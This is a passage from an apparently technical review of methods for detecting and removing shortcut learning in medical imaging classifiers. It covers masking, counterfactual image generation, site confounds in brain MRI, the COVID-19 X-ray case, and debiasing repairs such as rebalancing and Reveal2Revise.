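The networks seem to have relied on the disc, since they did well with it and about as badly as chance without it. But the outline also reveals the disc's size, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. When Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the masks of only the glaucoma images, the AUC of the network trained on cut-out discs rose to 1.0. That network evidently treated a larger visible area as a sign of glaucoma, so its AUC of 0.78, the highest in the table, may partly reflect disc size.

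If a model still separates the groups when the relevant region is missing, the rest of the image contains enough information to tell them apart. Whether this is a shortcut depends on whether the disease is visible there too. If performance falls to chance, the model probably needs the missing region, but it may use the wrong property of that region, as the network trained on cut-out discs did.

### Inserting a cue into images that lack it

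Removing a cue shows whether a prediction depends on it, and inserting the cue shows whether it can change a prediction on its own, as the watermark did with the horse classifier. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier studies that did the same with surgical markings and coloured patches on photographs of skin.

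The measure is the average change in the predicted probability over *N* images:

Δ = (1/N) Σ [ p(image with the cue) − p(image without the cue) ]

The comparison should include an irrelevant object of similar size and contrast, pasted in the same place. If a ruler and a blank strip of card both raise the predicted probability of skin cancer by 0.2, the model reacts to any foreign object. If only the ruler raises it, the model has learned to associate rulers with skin cancer.

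A positive result of this kind is strong evidence, because only the cue differs between the two images. It does not show how often the cue determines the diagnosis in practice, which also depends on how many real images contain it. A negative result may only mean that the pasted cue looked too artificial, or that the model uses it only in combination with something else. Pasting also requires a cue with a clear shape and place, so researchers cannot use it to test the effect of a scanner or of ageing on brain images.

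### Generating a counterfactual image

Generative models can make such changes. A counterfactual image is a version of the input with one attribute changed and the rest as similar as possible. Weng and colleagues made theirs with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. Their procedure for removing a pacemaker from a chest X-ray works as follows:

1. Add a moderate amount of random noise to the X-ray, so that its main structure survives.
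2. Let the diffusion model remove a little of the noise.
3. Use a separate classifier that recognises pacemakers to push the image towards "no pacemaker".
4. Find the area where the new image differs most from the original, and restore the original everywhere else.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the noise is gone. Step 4 starts only halfway through, when the image is clear enough.

To test whether the method detects shortcuts, Weng and colleagues trained networks with known amounts of bias. In the most biased training set, every image with the disease contained the cue. In the balanced set, half of them did. The researchers then removed the cue from test images that had it and inserted it into those that did not:

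| Diagnosis and cue | Diseased training images with the cue | Fall in probability after removal | Rise in probability after insertion | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| | 75% | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| | 50% | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Pneumothorax, chest drain | 100% | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| | 75% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| | 50% | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
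| Skin cancer, ruler | 100% | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| | 75% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The changes grew with the bias for all three cues, as they should if the method works. Researchers should test both removing and inserting a cue, because a study that only removed chest drains would have almost missed that shortcut. In the most biased network, removing a drain lowered the predicted probability of pneumothorax by only 0.04, but inserting one raised it by 0.22. Removal may have had less effect because traces of the drain remained after the edit, or because the network found other evidence in those X-rays.

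The last column shows the size of the changes regardless of direction. For the balanced pacemaker network it is 0.12, although the average changes in the two directions are close to zero. Editing an image evidently moves individual predictions up and down even when the network has learned no shortcut, so a change of 0.12 would be hard to interpret without a balanced network for comparison.

A generator can also change more than the researchers intended. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used a text-guided generator to add diseases to chest X-rays that had shown none. A radiologist and a resident judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. Every diagnostic model the team tested changed its predictions for diseases that the generator had not been asked to add. In Ark+, a large general-purpose model, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for the other conditions by 20 to 58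 percentile points.

Cooke and colleagues interpret this as shortcut learning, but a model that predicted an enlarged heart may have been right. The generator also added an enlarged heart to 92% of the images in which they had asked for fluid in the lungs, and to 35% to 50% of those for the other conditions. This explains less well why predictions of a hernia also changed when the generator added fluid in the lungs.

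### Counterfactuals based on a causal model

Some generators start from a causal model, a set of assumptions about which variables influence the image. Suppose the brightness of an X-ray is x = 3v + u, where *v* is 1 if the beam entered from the front and 0 if it entered from the back, and *u* stands for everything else about the patient. To predict how an image with v = 1 and x = 5 would look from the other direction, the generator first computes u = 5 − 3 = 2, then sets *v* to 0, which gives x = 2. It keeps *u* the same so that the new image shows the same patient.

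*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) did this with a neural network in place of the simple formula. Beam direction is a plausible shortcut because very sick patients often lie down for an X-ray, so the beam enters from the front. The researchers trained ten networks to detect effusion, each on data with a stronger association between effusion and beam direction than the last. They then changed the apparent direction in the test images and counted how often the diagnosis changed.

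The share of changed diagnoses rose from 11% in the network without the added bias to 47% in the most biased one. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten networks and did not reveal the problem. As in the pacemaker experiment, the unbiased network is needed for comparison, since a rate of 11% on its own could look like a mild shortcut.

Xing and colleagues also tested whether the generator returned the same image when no change was requested, whether changing an attribute and then changing it back restored the original, and whether separate classifiers detected the new attribute but no other differences. In the third test, one classifier detected the new beam direction in 99.6% of the altered images, but another detected the original effusion status in only 73%. When apparent age was changed instead, the second classifier detected the original effusion status in 83%.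 Altering the beam direction may therefore sometimes have changed the signs of effusion, which would explain some of the changed diagnoses.

The method also assumes that no unmeasured variable influences both the image and the attributes, an assumption Xing and colleagues consider unlikely to hold in real data. Brain scans present a further problem because anatomy is three-dimensional, and changing the size of one structure should affect its neighbours. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025) adapted six generative models to this task in *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation*, and say that realistic results that respect anatomy are still difficult to achieve.

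If the generator passes such checks and the prediction changes much more than an unbiased model's does, that is good evidence that the diagnosis depends on the altered attribute. A small change is reassuring only if the generator altered every trace of the attribute, including those that people cannot see.

### Removing the scanning site from a Parkinson's model

In *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026) changed the activations in the network's second-to-last layer, which are the numbers the final layer uses to compute the diagnosis. This meant they didn't have to generate a realistic brain image.

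The data were structural MRI scans of 426 people with Parkinson's disease and 409 healthy people from nine sites. The researchers trained a causal generative model to produce counterfactual activations for the same scans with the influence of one attribute, such as site or sex, removed. They then measured how well the diagnostic network performed with the altered activations. The measure of shortcut use is the loss in AUC:

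Shortcut use = AUC(original activations) − AUC(attribute removed)

Removing site lowered the AUC from 0.74 to 0.65, a loss of 0.09. Since chance is 0.5, site accounts for more than a third of the network's advantage over guessing. Removing sex changed the AUC by only 0.004.

This is more informative than showing that a second classifier can predict the site from the same activations. The result for sex also makes it less likely that the AUC fell merely because the procedure damaged the activations. But removing information about sex may have required much smaller changes than removing information about site, so the comparison is imperfect.

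The whole drop in AUC is due to a shortcut only if site is unrelated to the disease. If some hospitals recruited patients with more advanced Parkinson's, removing the influence of site could also remove part of the disease signal. The remaining AUC of 0.65 may not come from the disease either, because the network could use medication effects or head motion that occur at every site. The method changes activations rather than images, so it does not show where in the brain the information about site lies.

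### Counterfactual maps for fMRI

The tests so far begin with a suspected feature. DreaMR, the method of Bedel and Çukur, begins with the decision and looks for a small, realistic change to an fMRI recording that would reverse it:

1. Add noise to the recording.
2. Remove the noise in four stages, using diffusion networks trained on fMRI recordings without their labels.
3. At the end of each stage, move the recording in the direction that makes the classifier more confident in the other class.
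4. Subtract the new recording from the original to obtain a map of what changed.

Bedel and Çukur tested DreaMR on classifiers that predicted a person's sex from recordings made at rest or during a film, and on a classifier that identified which of seven tasks a person was doing. DreaMR changed the recordings less than five other counterfactual methods did. To check that the changes were also meaningful, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the generated recordings and tested it on real ones. It identified the task with 85.8% accuracy, compared with 83.5% when trained on recordings from the next best method.

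The generated recordings therefore contain real differences between the tasks. The original classifier may not have used all of those differences, because the diffusion networks may add changes of their own to keep the recording realistic. The study also did not compare patients with controls.

If a model is suspected of recognising controls by their language network, researchers could use DreaMR to alter controls' scans until the model classifies them as patients, then check whether language activity has weakened. The changed classification alone would not show that the model uses the language network, because DreaMR is designed to change it. If language activity did weaken, a sensible next test would be to mask or alter only that activity. If it did not, the model might still use the language network, because DreaMR may have found an easier way to change the classification.

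### The COVID-19 X-ray investigation

In 2020, researchers built thousands of models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans, and many reported excellent results. Alex DeGrave and Joseph Janizek, doctoral students in Su-In Lee's laboratory at the University of Washington, suspected that the models were relying on shortcuts. The university's Allen School (2021) reports that they were worried about data sets in which all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another.

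DeGrave and Janizek's first obstacle was that research teams had published instructions for building their models but not the trained models. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the pair designed a model representative of dozens of studies and trained hundreds of variants, because random differences in training can lead to different shortcuts.

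They first tested the models on X-rays from outside hospitals and found the drop in performance mentioned earlier. They then trained models on a second data set, whose images all came from one region and so seemed less likely to contain this bias. The performance of those models dropped similarly on outside data. The drops suggested that the models had learned something specific to their training data, but did not show what it was.

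Some explanation maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted possible shortcuts in the corners of the image, the diaphragm, or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

The team next trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. When they fed the altered images to the original models, the models usually changed their diagnosis. DeGrave concluded that the generative networks had altered features the diagnostic models used. This shows only that at least some of the changes affected the diagnosis, and those changes could have included real signs of disease as well as differences between the sources.

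In the last test, the researchers isolated one cue by swapping the written markers between paired positive and negative X-rays. The models' performance depended on these markers, which have no medical connection to COVID-19. The swap confirmed a shortcut that the maps had only suggested, but it did not show how much of the drop at outside hospitals came from the markers rather than from other differences between the data sets.

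## Does the model still work when the shortcut is removed from the data?

Researchers can mask a region or swap a written marker one image at a time, but age, scanner settings and attention may affect the image across the whole brain. For these, researchers often find it easier to change the data set so that the suspected feature no longer predicts the diagnosis. They can then test the existing model on the changed data or train a new one on it.

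### Predicting the diagnosis without a scan

Before changing the data, researchers can find out how much a confounder could contribute to a model's performance. They predict the diagnosis from the confounder alone and compare the results with those of the scan-based model.

Sen, Borle and colleagues (2018), in *A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism*, trained classifiers on structural and resting fMRI scans from two public collections. Accuracy on people left out of training was 67.3% for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and 64.3% for autism. By the paper's counts, 163 of the 263 people scanned at New York University for the ADHD collection had the diagnosis, compared with 9 of 98 in Pittsburgh and none of 61 in St. Louis. A rule that gave everyone the more common label at their site would be right for 66.0% of the people in the ADHD collection and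 55.8% of those in the autism collection.

For ADHD, predictions from the scans were therefore only slightly more accurate than predictions from the site name alone, while for autism the gain was larger. The comparison is rough because the site counts cover everyone, while the accuracies come only from held-out people. It also does not show that the ADHD model used site, since two models can be equally accurate for different reasons. A stricter test would add the scans to the site-only model and check whether its predictions improve.

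A confounder can only become a shortcut if it also leaves a trace in the image. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, measure both conditions with G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. It received wider attention in August 2026 through The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*. The tool calculates an attribute's "utility", the amount by which knowing the attribute A reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

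Utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H measures uncertainty in bits. In the earlier example, with 80% of patients on scanner A and 80% of controls on scanner B, knowing the scanner reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so the utility is 0.28 bits. To measure "detectability", the tool trains a network to predict the attribute from the image and calculates how much information the predictions contain about the true values. If the disease changes the image, the tool trains separate networks for patients and controls, because a single network might predict the scanner from signs of the disease.

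Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions. The year of the photograph and its original height and width had the highest combinations of utility (about 0.05) and detectability (0.86 to 0.89). The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, but traces of the original size evidently remained, probably because the original size depended on the camera or clinic. Skin colour was moderately detectable (0.42) but had a utility of zero, so it could not have served as a shortcut on its own in this dataset.

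A utility of 0.05 is roughly what a two-valued attribute would have if it matched an evenly split label 63% of the time. To estimate the possible damage, the researchers planted an easily visible mark with the same utility, trained a classifier, and reversed the mark's association with the label in the test images. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is roughly the worst case, because real traces are harder to see than the mark and their association with the label seldom reverses completely. G-AUDIT examines the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model, so it shows which shortcuts are available rather than which ones a model uses. It also covers only recorded attributes.

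### Matched groups and reversed groups

Researchers can test an existing model on patients and controls matched on the suspected confounder. If the model relied on the confounder, its AUC should fall in the matched group. However, matching can exclude many participants. In the scanner example, keeping equal numbers of patients and controls from each scanner leaves only 80 of the 200 participants.

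Reversing the association is a harsher test. In the invented story-listening study, the language response separated attentive controls from tired patients with an AUC of 0.80. Suppose the researchers then test attentive patients and tired controls. The AUC will fall to 0.20 if the response depends only on attention, but stay at 0.80 if it depends only on the disease. Values in between would suggest a mixture.

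In their 2026 benchmark, Müller and Berens show why the reversed test is useful. They trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, on data in which 95% of the images came from men with fluid or women without it. The AUC was 0.79 on both the collection's standard test set and a balanced one, where sex did not predict the diagnosis. On a reversed test set, it was 0.46. The standard test set probably contained little association between sex and fluid, so balancing it changed almost nothing. Held-out images with the same bias as the training data would have been a fair comparison for the balanced result.

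A model that used only sex would have scored 0.05 on the reversed set. The network must therefore have learned something about the disease as well, but not enough to outweigh the shortcut.

Matching should not remove every difference between patients and controls. *Towards accurate and unbiased imaging-based differentiation of Parkinson's disease, progressive supranuclear palsy* matched the two groups for age, sex and head motion, but not for scores on a short test of mental ability. The paper acknowledges that these scores could have contributed to the classification. But cognitive problems are part of the diseases it studied, and selecting only patients without them would have produced an unusual group.

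### Information that a model contains but may not use

Researchers also commonly check whether a diagnostic network's internal features contain information about a confounder, such as site, age or sex. They freeze the trained network, replace its last layer, and train only the new layer to predict the confounder. If the new layer succeeds, the features contain that information, but the original last layer may have ignored it.

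Brain scans contain information about the site that produced them. Using 1,880 scans of people with Parkinson's disease and healthy people, Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, trained a network to recognise which of 41 sites had produced a scan. Accuracy was 85% both before and after software matched the brightness of every scan to a common reference. It was 54% with maps that showed only how each brain had to stretch or shrink to fit a template. Some of the site information in these maps may reflect the people at each site rather than the equipment, since age contributed to the predictions.

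*Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification* (Souza, Winder and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a Parkinson's classifier trained on that database was actually classifying scans by site. The classifier was 74% accurate. A new last layer trained on its frozen features predicted the scanner model with 79% accuracy, sex with 75% and site with 71%.

The result for sex is less impressive than it looks. Men made up 262 of the 402 people in the test set, so always answering "male" would have been right 65% of the time. The new layer recognised 92% of the men but only 45% of the women. Parkinson's disease was about equally common in men and women in this database, so sex alone could not have helped to predict the diagnosis. Encoding sex may still have been useful, because a brain volume that is normal for a woman might be low for a man, and a model that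 adjusts for this could detect disease better. Drenkow and colleagues make the general point that an attribute can be relevant to a task even in perfectly balanced data.

Site and scanner were associated with the diagnosis, so Souza and colleagues tested them further with mediation analysis. This method divides the association between the true and the predicted diagnosis into a direct part and a part that passes through a third variable, here the site or scanner that the new layer had predicted:

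| Third variable | Direct effect | Effect through the variable |
|---|---|---|
| Site | 1.490 | 1.499 |
| Scanner | 2.003 | 0.728 |

If the estimates are taken at face value, about half of the association passed through site and about a quarter through scanner. Souza and colleagues note that the indirect effect of site was larger than the direct one, but the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect runs from 1.118 to 2.002.

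The analysis may also count real signs of disease as site effects. If one site scanned mostly patients, a feature that detects Parkinson's disease would also help the new layer predict that site. Training the layer separately on patients and controls, as G-AUDIT does, would reduce this problem. The experiment described earlier, in which a team with some of the same members removed the influence of site from a network's activations, provides more direct evidence that a Parkinson's classifier can rely partly on site.

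A network can contain information without relying on it. Müller and Berens showed this most clearly in an experiment on handwritten digits, where the shortcut was stroke thickness. In an ordinary network, thickness could be predicted from the features used for the main task with 80% accuracy, and the AUC on reversed data was 0.88. In one of the networks trained to avoid the shortcut, thickness could be predicted with 98% accuracy, yet the AUC on reversed data was higher, at 0.97.

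### Shortcut testing

Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute gives better evidence than measuring it once. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues introduced this idea in 2023 in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. Researchers train a series of models to diagnose a disease and also predict an attribute such as age. They can push some models to encode age strongly and others to discard it by changing how the age task affects the layers that both tasks share.

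For each model, they then measure how well its features predict age and how much its diagnostic performance differs between age groups. If the difference grows as the models encode age more strongly, the models probably use age as a shortcut. If the difference stays the same, it may have another cause. For example, the disease could be harder to see in older people.

Training a network to discard information about age may also make it discard signs of disease that become more common with age. Researchers should also check overall accuracy, because a model that is equally inaccurate for everyone would look fair.

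### Testing at a new hospital

Testing a model on data from a new hospital can reveal unsuspected shortcuts, because scanner settings, recruitment and workflow all change at once. This also makes it hard to tell which change caused a drop in performance.

Even a model that detects only the disease can do worse at a new site. Suppose its average score is one standard deviation higher in patients than in controls, which gives an AUC of Φ(1/√2), or 0.76. If patients at the new hospital are at an earlier stage and the difference is half as large, the AUC falls to 0.64. Souza and colleagues add that sites can differ in their diagnostic criteria and in the experience of the doctors who assign the labels.

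The original result may also have been too good because the study was small. *Harmonization for Parkinson's Disease Multi-Dataset T1 MRI Morphometry Classification* reports that a classifier trained on a small group of people from one scanner can get perfect scores that may not hold in larger groups, as happened with one of its data sets.

Training a second model on the new hospital's own data helps separate these causes. If that model also reaches only 0.64, the task is probably harder there. If it reaches 0.76, the original model failed to use information that was available. A matched or reversed test set might then show whether a shortcut or unfamiliar image contrast caused the failure.

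A stable AUC at a new hospital does not rule out shortcuts that the hospitals share, such as the effects of a common drug.

### Retraining without the shortcut

If a network relied on a cue, a successful repair should improve its performance on data where the cue is misleading. Researchers can therefore repair a network to test whether it relied on the cue and to see whether the remaining signal is enough for a useful diagnosis.

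Rebalancing the training data is the simplest fix. In the X-ray experiment, men without fluid and women with fluid made up 5% of the training images. Müller and Berens trained the network on these rare combinations more often, so that sex no longer predicted the diagnosis. Because this adds no new patients, the network trains on images of the same few people many times.

Other repairs change what the network learns. In adversarial training, a second output tries to predict sex from the network's features while the network learns to make that impossible:

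L = L(diagnosis) − λ L(sex)

The minus sign rewards the shared layers for errors in predicting sex, and λ sets the strength of the reward. Feature disentanglement instead divides the features into one set for the diagnosis, z₁, and another for sex, z₂, and penalises any dependence D between them:

L = L(both tasks) + λ D(z₁, z₂)

The methods in the benchmark differ in how they measure D. Distance correlation checks whether pairs of images that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂. Another method uses a small neural network to estimate the mutual information between z₁ and z₂. The results for the X-rays were:

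| Method | AUC, balanced test | AUC, reversed test | Accuracy of predicting sex from the diagnostic features |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% |

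The best repairs also raised the AUC on balanced data from 0.79 to 0.88. The original network had apparently made little use of visible signs of disease because sex predicted the diagnosis so well in the training data.

Müller and Berens recommend combining distance correlation with rebalancing, but on the X-rays the combination scored 0.01 higher than rebalancing alone on the reversed test, well within the variation between training runs. The gain was larger on retinal scans with an artificial imaging fault as the shortcut, where the AUC on reversed data was 0.74 with neither method, 0.90 with rebalancing and 0.98 with both. Estimating mutual information worked without rebalancing, but training on the X-rays took 52 minutes, compared with 3 for the combination.

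The last method in the table did poorly. Müller and Berens suggest this may be because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed, but the formula in the paper points to a simpler reason. The penalty compares the overall distribution of z₁ with that of z₂, and these distributions are the same if z₁ and z₂ are identical. A network could therefore satisfy the penalty by storing the same information in both instead of separating it.

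A repair that changes nothing does not prove the original model was sound. On the handwritten digits, repairs brought no substantial gain until the association in the training data exceeded 85%. A network may also have several shortcuts and switch to another when it loses one. If performance falls on every test set, the repair may have removed part of the disease signal.

### The Reveal2Revise cycle

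The benchmark started with a known shortcut. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, extend a procedure called Reveal2Revise, which begins by looking for unknown ones:

1. Reveal possible shortcuts by looking for unusual groups of explanation maps or internal features, and ask experts to judge them.
2. Model the shortcut as a direction in the network's internal features.
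3. Revise the network so that it relies less on that direction or on the pixels that contain the cue.
4. Evaluate the network again, and repeat the cycle if necessary.

In the first step, grouping ordinary LRP maps of skin photographs revealed the dark circle left by the microscope, which always appears in the same place, but not rulers, whose position varies. Grouping the relevance of internal features revealed both. But a cue that dominates the network's decisions may not look unusual. When the researchers added noise to recordings of the heart's electrical activity, the affected recordings formed a coherent group but did not stand out as outliers.

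For the second step, the researchers collect images with and without the cue and find a direction *h* that separates the model's internal features *a* for the two groups. The score h · a measures how strongly the cue appears in an image, which can help people find examples they missed. In one network, the score had an AUC of 0.98 for detecting pacemakers in X-rays.

One repair removes this direction while the network makes a prediction. In its simplest form, with *h* scaled to length 1, the calculation is:

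a′ = a − (h · a)h

Suppose an image has the features (2, 1), where the first number measures a sign of disease, and the cue's direction *h* is (0.6, 0.8). The cue's score is the dot product of the two, which is 2. Subtracting 2*h* from the features leaves (0.8, −0.6). This reduces the cue's score to zero, but it also reduces the sign of disease from 2 to 0.8, because the cue's direction overlaps with that of the disease. Pahde and colleagues call this "collateral damage".

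The alternative is to continue training with a penalty. One version penalises the gradient at the pixels that contain the cue, and another penalises the gradient along *h*. To test the repairs, the researchers planted a black circle in some photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer, and trained three types of network. They then added the circle to test images of every class:

| Network and repair | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, circle on every image | Share of relevance on the circle |
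|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, no repair | 85% | 25% | 45% |
| VGG16, pixel penalty | 82% | 73% | 5% |
| VGG16, direction penalty | 82% | 64% | 28% |
| VGG16, direction removed | 42% | 58% | 21% |
| ResNet50, no repair | 87% | 28% | 55% |
| ResNet50, pixel penalty | 84% | 51% | 53% |
| ResNet50, direction penalty | 86% | 76% | 42% |
| ResNet50, direction removed | 82% | 59% | 44% |
| Vision transformer, no repair | 81% | 27% | 16% |
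| Vision transformer, pixel penalty | 77% | 59% | 7% |
| Vision transformer, direction penalty | 81% | 31% | 14% |
| Vision transformer, direction removed | 81% | 30% | 14% |

All three unrepaired networks depended heavily on the circle, and no repair worked best for all of them. Removing the direction halved the VGG16 network's accuracy on ordinary images, while a more selective version, which edits only images that seem to contain the circle, kept it at 84%. The direction penalty worked well for ResNet50 but barely helped the vision transformer, although the transformer had relied on the circle just as clearly. Researchers who tried only that repair on the transformer might have wrongly concluded that the circle did not matter.

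These figures come from a planted cue that the researchers could add to any image. For a real shortcut such as head motion, it would be harder to build a test set that has the cue in every class.

### A cleaner map after repair

An explanation map that no longer highlights the shortcut is weak evidence that a repair worked if the repair trained the network to produce such a map, because training lowers whatever quantity the researchers penalise. The maps of the relevance-guided Alzheimer's network described earlier had this problem.

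With the direction penalty, the vision transformer's sensitivity to the circle fell from 1.47 to 0.00, but its accuracy with the circle on every image rose only from 27% to 31%. The researchers measured sensitivity as the gradient along *h*, which is also what the penalty reduces. In photographs from inside the digestive tract, where the cue was a planted timestamp, sensitivity fell from 0.45 to 0.00 and accuracy stayed at 42%.

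A network can keep the penalty low and still depend on the cue in at least two ways. It can use the cue through a different direction from the one researchers estimated. Its output can also level off, as in the flat function described earlier, so that small changes to the cue have no effect but removing it entirely does. The penalty and any map based on the same gradient would then both fail to detect the dependence.

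A model's behaviour can also improve while its maps look worse. In the heart recordings, applying the pixel-type penalty to the noisy time span lowered the false alarm rate from 43% to 32% on recordings with the added noise. The share of relevance on that time span nevertheless rose from 48% to 57%.
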